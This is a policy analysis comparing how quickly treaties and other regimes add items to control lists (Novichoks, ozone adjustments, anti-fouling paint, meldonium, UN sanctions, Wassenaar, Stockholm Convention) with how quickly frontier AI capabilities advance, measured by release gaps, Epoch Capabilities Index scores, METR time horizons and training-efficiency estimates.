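The UN Security Council can put a person on a worldwide sanctions list about two weeks after a government proposes the name. No treaty on chemicals, species or drugs is nearly that fast. The quickest lists of substances take about a year from proposal to binding date, and adding the Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 600 days. Most of the fast procedures count silence as consent, and several let a standing body act between conferences. They slow down sharply once a government objects. When they move fast, they tend to harm people who learn too late that the list affects them.

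### Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not a list names it. Its three lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no known uses except in weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. The schedules took effect with the treaty in 1997, and states did not change them for 23 years.

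Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party propose a change to the treaty's lists. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's permanent body, has 60 days to evaluate the proposal. The Executive Council, a standing committee of member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation, including those 60. If the Council favours the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If any state objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the OPCW's notice, with no opt-out. An unopposed listing should therefore take about 360 days (90 + 90 + 180), plus the time needed to send the notice.

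In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes what followed. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a listing on 16 October 2018, and the Council backed it 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Russia let that decision pass without supporting it, but objected on 9 April, about five days before the silence period ended.

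The conference approved the listing on 27 November 2019. The OPCW notified states 13 days later, and the listing became binding on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Kelle gives 20 June, apparently by mistake. The process took 600 days, or just under 20 months. Without the objection, the silence period would have ended in mid-April 2019, and the same steps would have taken about 373 days.

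The extra seven and a half months allowed Schedule 1 to cover another class of warfare agents, the carbamates, as well as the Novichoks. Russia had made its own proposal in November 2018, but the Council voted it down, largely because one of its five parts did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1. Russia revised the proposal over the following months, and the conference adopted both proposals together. Russia dropped its objection once other states had accepted its alternative, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

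The 600 days do not include the long wait before the proposal. Books and articles had described Novichoks for years, and the OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011, but nobody could verify the published chemical structures. Even after the Salisbury attack, governments took seven months to propose adding them to the schedules. On 4 April 2018, Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules, and two weeks later Russia asked the OPCW to draft a change. Kelle explains that these governments had not fully understood that a state had to formally propose a change first.

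In August 2020, just over two months after the listing became binding, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that wasn't on any of the schedules. Its structure combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals. The treaty's general ban still made its use as a weapon illegal, but the declaration and inspection rules for listed chemicals didn't apply to it. Kelle therefore recommends that the parties reaffirm the general ban. A faster listing procedure would not have helped much, since the parties had just updated the list.

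### Montreal adjustments and the Kigali Amendment

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on substances it already controls faster than they can add new ones. They tighten limits through an adjustment, which takes effect automatically. To add a substance, they have to amend the treaty, and the amendment needs ratification, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) explains.

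The Montreal Protocol's secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties seek consensus but can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote if they don't reach it, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's industry ministry. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes a clause that makes the adjustment binding on all parties six months after the depositary's notice.

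The parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and it became binding 242 days later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The notice accounted for 60 of those days. An earlier set, agreed in London on 29 June 1990, took 251 days, based on dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Including the six months before the meeting, the minimum time from proposal to binding date is about 14 months.

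Adjustments can make large changes. In 2007 the parties used one to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of cooling gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007) cut developed countries' consumption to a quarter of its baseline from 2010 and to zero from 2020, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2013 and reach zero by 2030, with a similar allowance. This case doesn't fit Gehring's observation that treaty-makers mostly keep quick procedures for minor details. The parties had already accepted that HCFCs had to go and only had to agree on how soon.

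HFCs, which replaced many of the older gases, needed the slow procedure because the Protocol did not cover them. They don't damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Governments negotiated for seven years before they adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). It entered into force 808 days later, on 1 January 2019. HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, and at that rate it would rise by 23–36% in 808 days.

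Ratification did not delay the start date. Governments had chosen 1 January 2019 on condition that 20 parties ratified by then, and they met that condition on 17 November 2017, according to the SDG Knowledge Hub's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming*. They spent the last 410 of the 808 days waiting for the agreed date.

Ratification had a much larger effect on how many countries the amendment covers. The 1995 adjustments bound every party in eight months. By contrast, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by mid-November 2026, ten years after it was adopted. Madagascar became bound only on 8 November 2026, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026).

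### Tacit acceptance at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted "tacit acceptance", which treats silence as consent, after its older method failed. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but two thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment, and too few got around to it. Under the replacement treaty of 1974, a committee adopts a technical change by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time.

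The IMO convention on anti-fouling paint, which keeps barnacles and algae off ships' hulls, uses the same method to change its control list. A change normally counts as accepted 12 months after adoption, unless more than a third of the parties object, and becomes binding six months after that. On 17 June 2021 the IMO's environment committee added cybutryne, a chemical that kills algae. The ban on applying it began 563 days later, on 1 January 2023, almost exactly the 18 months set by the rules. Ships that already had cybutryne in their outer coating had to remove or seal it when they next renewed the paint, and no later than five years after the last application.

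Eighteen months is about how long a Stockholm Convention listing typically takes to become binding after adoption. Tacit acceptance brought shipping rules into force much faster than ratification had, but it isn't especially fast compared with the process in other treaties that use annexes. A party that objects to a change in the paint list can still opt out of it.

### Doping and sanctions

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a new list of banned substances every year, normally by 1 October, and it takes effect on 1 January. WADA is a private foundation, so its list binds sports bodies through their own rules. Governments follow it through UNESCO's 2005 convention against doping, which includes the list as an annex. States have 45 days to object to a change, and only objections from two thirds of them can stop it. An approved change becomes binding 45 days after a further notice.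 The treaty's own steps can therefore take as little as three months.

On 1 January 2015, WADA began monitoring how many athletes took meldonium, a heart drug made in Latvia, but did not yet ban it. Its executive committee approved a ban on 16 September. The ban took effect on 1 January 2016, 107 days after approval and exactly a year after monitoring began.

More than a hundred athletes tested positive for meldonium in the next few months. The best known, the tennis player Maria Sharapova, had taken it for ten years and said she had not read the updated list. Some athletes said they had stopped before the ban began in January, and nobody could tell whether they were right. The year of monitoring had measured how common the drug was, but research had not established how long it stays in the body. In April 2016 WADA told anti-doping bodies how to treat low concentrations while studies continued.

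UN sanctions lists move faster still. The Security Council's committee on Al-Qaida and ISIL has the same 15 members as the Council. A state proposes a name, the chair circulates it, and the name normally goes on the list if no committee member objects within ten working days. All UN members must then freeze the person's assets without delay. They can't opt out, because the UN Charter obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions.

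Even here one objection can cause a long delay. The United States, Britain and France proposed listing Masood Azhar, the leader of the Pakistani militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, on 27 February 2019, after the group claimed a bombing that killed 40 Indian police officers. China put the proposal on hold on 13 March, the last day for objections. It lifted the hold seven weeks later, and the committee listed Azhar on 1 May, 63 days after the proposal. But India had first asked for the listing in 2009, and earlier Chinese holds had blocked it for years.

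Speed also makes mistakes more likely, and they can be hard to undo. The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the EU measure that froze his assets, because he had not been given a chance to see or answer the evidence. The UN Security Council created an independent ombudsperson the following year to review such cases. The committee removed Kadi's name in October 2012, eleven years after adding it.

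### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is a political understanding rather than a treaty. Its 42 member governments keep a common list of weapons and sensitive civilian technologies whose export they control. They normally update the list once a year, in December. Every member, including Russia, has to agree to each change, and a change has no legal effect until each government writes it into its own export rules.

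In December 2013 members agreed to control systems that create or operate "intrusion software", which gets past a device's defences to extract data or change how it works. The European Union put the change into law about a year later. When the United States published draft rules in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need an export licence to tell a foreign colleague about a software flaw. The US government renegotiated the text with the other members, and they narrowed it in December 2017. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

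Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement found it harder to reach consensus after Russia, also a member, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 several members, including Britain, France, Canada and the United States, introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology without waiting for the arrangement to adopt them. The European Union added comparable items to its own list in 2025. This was faster than getting Russia to agree, but the controls applied only in the countries that adopted them.

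### The lags compared

The table gives each lag in days, calculated from the dates above. The count for meldonium starts when WADA began monitoring it, which is the closest equivalent to a nomination. The count for the Montreal adjustments starts on the deadline for circulating proposals.

| List and case | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to binding date | Total | Main reason for the speed or delay |
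|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions: Azhar, 2019 | 63 | 0 | 63 | Standing committee; silence counts as consent |
| Anti-doping: meldonium, 2016 | 258 | 107 | 365 | Yearly timetable; short notice |
| Montreal adjustments, 1995 | at least 185 | 242 | at least 427 | Agreed target; two-thirds vote available; no opt-out |
| Chemical weapons: Novichoks, 2020 | 407 | 193 | 600 | Standing council and narrow target, but one objection |
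| IMO: cybutryne, 2023 | not calculated | 563 | over 563 | Majority vote; silence counts as consent |
| Kigali Amendment, 2019 | about 7 years | 808 | about 9 years | New substances, so ratification |
| Wassenaar: intrusion software, in the US | not calculated | about 3,000 | over 3,000 | Consensus, then national law |

CITES, at 251 days, is faster than every list in the table except the sanctions list, but that figure excludes most of the expert work. The Stockholm Convention's median is 66 months, or about 2,000 days.

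The fast cases also had easier subjects. Few people's livelihoods depend on nerve agents, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol had already agreed to phase out the substances whose limits they adjusted. By contrast, farmers depend on chlorpyrifos, and products worldwide contain MCCPs. If the Stockholm Convention adopted the chemical weapons procedure, governments would probably object far more often, and most listings would still go to the conference.

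### UV-328 and users who find out late

The parties to the Stockholm Convention reopened the listing of UV-328, a plastic additive, in spring 2025, about ten weeks after the listing became binding, because the review had missed the additive's use in aircraft sealants and adhesives. They exempted that use, but the exemption did not take effect until 9 October 2026, so the treaty's controls applied to it for 19 months.

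The unusually quick review may not be to blame, since Dechlorane Plus spent a year longer in committee and has a similar problem. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that makers of semiconductors and medical devices have learned only recently that their supply chains contain Dechlorane Plus. An Irish observer told the review committee in 2025 that the semiconductor industry knew both chemicals were under review but didn't know it used them until a supplier outside the EU said so late in the process.

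A manufacturer at the end of a supply chain often can't tell what is in the parts it buys. A car has up to 9,000 components, and many chemical suppliers don't disclose ingredients until a law requires it. Xuezhi Xiao, the committee's Chinese member, said data are easier to collect once there is a legal duty to regulate a substance or disclose information about it. If so, some of the information a longer review is supposed to produce will appear only after the substance is listed.

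The aerospace industry still wants more time. Its representatives called the committee's final stage, which considers uses and substitutes, "too short". They said that companies first find many uses in an internal search, then rule some out as suppliers reply. Finland's member and a Canadian observer saw benefits in letting that stage run for two years for some chemicals. Several others preferred to contact industry earlier, while the committee is still deciding whether the chemical is dangerous. That seems better, because it would give companies at least an extra year to search without delaying the listing.

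Late information also weakens listings, because governments that are unsure whether they need an exemption may ask for one "just in case". The campaign network IPEN made this complaint about the 2025 listings. An American observer disagreed, noting that the treaty doesn't require governments to justify their requests and arguing that small continuing uses matter less than ending most production. Granting short exemptions that lapse unless someone shows they still need them could meet both concerns.

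### Are there too many nominations?

The environmental chemists Frank Wania and Michael McLachlan argued in *The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads*, published around the turn of 2025, that the convention already lists chemicals too readily. Ten researchers replied in *Correspondence on “The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads”* (Scheringer, Ashta and colleagues, 2025), which quotes the main claims it disputes.

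Wania and McLachlan argue that many more chemicals could now pass the first-stage screening, so nominations and listings could grow considerably. Countries might then be unable to carry out all the controls, which could "jeopardize the acceptance of the convention". They also think that the screening has lost its purpose because it now excludes few chemicals, and that bans can push manufacturers towards substitutes just as harmful.

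Scheringer and colleagues reply that countries that can't keep up should get help implementing the listings, and that holding back nominations would leave people exposed. They see the screening stage as a useful basis for the longer risk profile even when every chemical passes. They add that governments screen chemicals themselves before nominating them, because a nomination takes a lot of work and nobody wants to do that work for an unimportant chemical. They also say that harmful substitutes are a risk under any kind of regulation.

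There is little sign so far of the feared surge in nominations. The review committee had one chemical to assess in 2025 and three in 2026. But the number of nominations understates the work, because recent listings cover whole groups of chemicals. The brominated dioxins could include up to 4,200 variants, and the aerospace industry identified 82 registry numbers to check when it looked for MCCPs. This strengthens Wania and McLachlan's concern about capacity, which several governments share. Scheringer and colleagues are right that slowing nominations would be a poor way to help those governments, but many of them lack the money and staff to improve implementation.

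Their other argument is that complaints about too many nominations challenge every state's equal right to make them. This is less convincing, because a state can have the right to nominate a chemical and still make a poor choice.

The two sides also disagree about UV-328. The case for listing it relied partly on seabirds that had swallowed plastic debris on remote islands. Wania and McLachlan object that, by this reasoning, any chemical found in floating plastic could count as travelling long distances. They suggest that the plastic might have come from fishing gear used nearby, and that the committee should have used the median measurement instead of an unusually high one.

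Scheringer and colleagues answer that a chemical must also be persistent, be toxic and build up in living things, and that UV-328 met all the criteria even without the evidence on plastic. They cite a study that found UV-328 on remote beaches in resin pellets, which come from coastal industrial areas, not fishing boats. They argue that the high measurements are real because birds that eat more than a hundred pieces of plastic accumulate the additive, while others may have none.

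The reply seems persuasive on whether UV-328 reaches remote places, because a few high readings can establish that. The median matters more for estimating how many birds are exposed and how much harm follows. A few high readings are less useful for judging whether the damage is large enough to need a worldwide ban. A quicker procedure would have given the committee less time to settle that question, although more monitoring would probably have helped more than another year of discussion.

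### Which delays are worth keeping?

At its quickest, the Stockholm Convention takes 54 months to list a chemical, and the 28 months of committee review are the part most likely to produce information. But the committee can defer a chemical for lack of evidence that nobody is able to supply. When it deferred the brominated dioxins for lack of proof that their long-range transport causes harm, one member could recall only one earlier chemical with such proof, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Fifteen members had supported moving ahead and revising the risk profile later if new evidence required it, which would have let the search for evidence continue without delaying the process.

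The one-year countdown makes governments more likely to consent, since those that run out of time to change their laws may opt out. The six months' notice before a conference helps for the same reason, especially for small governments that have few experts and need time to work out what a listing would mean for them. If a government had no time to read the proposal, its failure to object is weak evidence that it agrees.

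The seven-month wait for the depositary's notice is much harder to defend. The OPCW sent its notice in 13 days, and the legal text was already final in both cases. The extra year's wait for a conference when a chemical is nominated in an odd year is also mostly wasted, though a fixed meeting date can give governments a deadline for reaching a deal, as it did with the Novichoks.

Suppose the Stockholm Convention kept its 28-month scientific review but then used the chemical weapons procedure, with 90 days for objections and 180 days before the listing became binding. An unopposed listing would take 28 + 3 + 6 = 37 months, plus a couple of weeks for the notice. That is 17 months less than the current minimum and 29 less than the median. It would also halve the time governments have to change their laws, so a cautious version might keep the full year and take 43 months.

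Some updates don't need a new listing. The parties define groups such as the PFOA-related compounds in general terms, and the review committee keeps an "indicative list" of the substances that fall within each definition. The committee can add a substance to that list without an amendment, because the legal duty comes from the definition. Xiao has questioned the legal status of these lists, and the committee can't use them to control a substance outside the definition. But experts can use them to tell regulators and companies about a new variant within a year.

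A list that can be expanded quickly also has to be quick to correct. WADA issued its guidance on meldonium within four months of the ban, while Kadi waited eleven years to get off the sanctions list. The UV-328 exemption took 17 months to come into force after the parties to the Stockholm Convention agreed on it, because a correction has to go through the same notice and waiting period as a new ban.

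## How fast do frontier AI models change?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between them released a new flagship AI model about once a month from March 2023 to July 2026, but many were small updates. Since late 2024, a new model has set a record on a broad index of AI capability about every seven weeks, and a clear step up has taken about four months. Models that anyone can download catch up with the leading models after about four months. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls roughly sixfold a year. These intervals are all far shorter than the time most treaties take to add an item to a control list, but they measure different things, and any of them can change.

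### Flagship releases

The release interval depends on which releases one counts. The table lists the strongest general-purpose model each developer released under each new name or version number. It leaves out small models, coding models, OpenAI's "Pro" versions (which use more computation on each answer) and later models with the same number. The dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and include previews. GPT-4 Turbo is the exception, because Epoch dates it from a January 2024 version but OpenAI launched it in November 2023.

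| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Claude 2, 11 July 2023 | PaLM 2, 17 May 2023 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023 | Claude 2.1, 21 November 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Pro, 13 December 2023 |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, 29 February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 May 2024 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 February 2025 |
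| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March 2025 |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | |
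| GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | |

The median gaps below are calculated from these dates.

| Developer | Releases | Median gap (days) | Median gap since GPT-5 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 98 | 77 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 87 | 70 |
| Google | 7 | 182 | too few to say |
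| All three | 31 | 31 | 16 |

The figure for all three developers is low partly because they often launch within days of each other. In November 2025, for example, all three released a flagship within 11 days. At least four more flagships came out between July and late November 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra). That is about one a month, so the pace may have slowed from one every two weeks in the year to July.

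Small changes to the counting rule can change the median a lot. Google's median falls from 182 days to 93 if the count includes its small "Flash" models numbered 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. These arguably belong in the count, since Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the last Google model in the table. Release dates also don't measure how much better each new model is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

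The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale of ability, even if they were tested on different benchmarks. This is useful because models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, and developers may never run their new models on an old one.

According to Globaia, which republishes the index, Epoch calculates a single capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. It works out how hard each benchmark is from the models tested on several of them, much as pupils who sat different exams can be compared using those who sat more than one.

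Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index built only from maths questions:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, its chance is 73%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

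The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch also refits the index as it adds models and benchmarks, which changes old scores. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in an earlier dataset and 161.7 in the September 2026 data, so a difference of a point or two means little.

The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, reached 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The trend that Epoch fitted in September implied a leading score of about 168 by then, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. The new model was about five months ahead of the trend and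 at the top of that range. One model isn't enough to show that the trend has changed, especially on a scale that Epoch keeps refitting.

### Gaps between record-setting models

A fairer measure of the release interval counts only models that scored higher than every earlier model. The table lists the models that did this between September 2024 and August 2026, based on Epoch's scores and dates.

| Model | Released | ECI | Days since the previous record |
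|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | start of count |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 |
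| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 |

The median gap between new high scores is 52 days. Since GPT-5's release it has been 47 days, three times the median gap between flagship releases over the same period. Only 13 of the 31 flagship launches brought a new high score, even counting other versions released on the same day. Some flagships scored slightly lower than their predecessors, such as GPT-5.1 (149.6, against 150 for GPT-5) and Claude 2.1 (compared with Claude 2), though both differences are within the margin of error.

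Release counts were especially misleading in 2023. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it in February 2024. None of the five other flagship models released during that time matched GPT-4.

GPT-5 Pro set a record by beating GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, and the 90% range on its score is almost four points wide. If only rises of at least five points count, the steps after o1-mini are o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. These steps took 96, 233, 126 and 133 days, with a median of 130. The five-point threshold is arbitrary, but a rise that large is hard to explain as noise. For a treaty that lists capabilities, four months between steps is probably a better guide than one month between product launches.

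### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length here indicates difficulty, not how long the model itself works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR pays experts to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that links the model's chance of success to the human time. GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90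 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In its first study, METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's current fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate.

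The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change each horizon by more than a factor of two in either direction.

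A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was probably easy to achieve.

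The bigger problem is that models are becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was already at about 12 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. On tasks that long, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate, according to Metavert. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The 129-day figure therefore describes models up to early 2026 better than the newest ones.

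Success on tidy test tasks may also overstate what models do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. These results are a strong objection to treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. The objection matters less for a control on dangerous capabilities, since someone misusing a model could choose the tasks it does well.

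### Has progress accelerated?

Progress sped up in 2024, at least in programming and maths. Epoch's April 2026 analysis tested eight possible growth curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well the curve predicted the following months, and repeated this with more data.

Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and Epoch's maths index. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so it's unclear from this analysis whether the pace is still increasing.

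The fourth measure, based on a test of unusual machine-learning problems, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained their models for those conditions. The measures that did show acceleration cover subjects where a computer can check the answer, which makes them easy to train for. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

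The estimated size of the change depends on where the analysis places the break. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed it in April 2024 and found a rise from about 8 ECI points a year to about 15. The September 2026 analysis, which separates reasoning models from the others, gives rates of 6 and 14 points a year.

Progress may have accelerated a second time since late 2025. METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports the finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and says METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI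 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The public ECI scores give a rough check. The record rose by 13.7 points in the 390 days before GPT-5 Pro's release in October 2025, or about 13 points a year. It rose by another 12.2 points in the 245 days to Claude Fable 5, or about 18 a year. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, near the bottom of METR's range. If the second period runs to Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the first rate. These rates depend heavily on the end points chosen, but they make a moderate speed-up more likely than none.

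### Open-weight and Chinese models

A developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) lets anyone download and run the model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

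Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took a little longer to match closed models. It scored 151 when it came out on 20 April 2026, 153 days (five months) after Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to reach that level.

The two averages are slightly inconsistent, because at the usual 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four. Faster progress at the frontier in early 2026 and the way Epoch averaged the gaps could each explain some of the difference. The four-month figure is therefore a rough estimate for a short period.

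In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of between 4 and 14 months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this lag also covers closed models and was measured over a longer period than the open-weight lag. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, a level that GPT-5.4 Pro had passed 133 days earlier, which is near the short end of Epoch's range.

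These lags describe benchmark scores and may differ for some dangerous abilities. Still, they limit how long a control can rely on only a few companies having a capability. A government can't recall copies of an open-weight model the way it can order a company to withdraw a closed one.

### How quickly training becomes cheaper

Developers can reach the same level of ability with less computation each year by improving their training methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the computation required falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, it halves about every four and a half months, and a capability that takes 10^26 arithmetic operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

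Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with a little over a quarter of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 still scored 22 points higher. Some of that gain comes from the model reasoning as it answers, which takes more computation per use.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan adds that public estimates have usually been too high. A rule that identifies frontier models by the size of their training runs could therefore miss some of the most capable ones.

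The sixfold figure is less certain than it looks. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 44 over six years, or just under twofold a year.

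Several things could explain the gap. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and some improvements may help only at large scale. They also looked only at public methods and the first stage of training, which excludes companies' secret methods and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The sixfold figure seems closer to what a leading developer can achieve, though a small outside group may improve much more slowly.

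### Faster pretraining and a shelved model

In November 2026 OpenAI published data suggesting that one part of AI development had suddenly sped up. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a common measure for safety standards.

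*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

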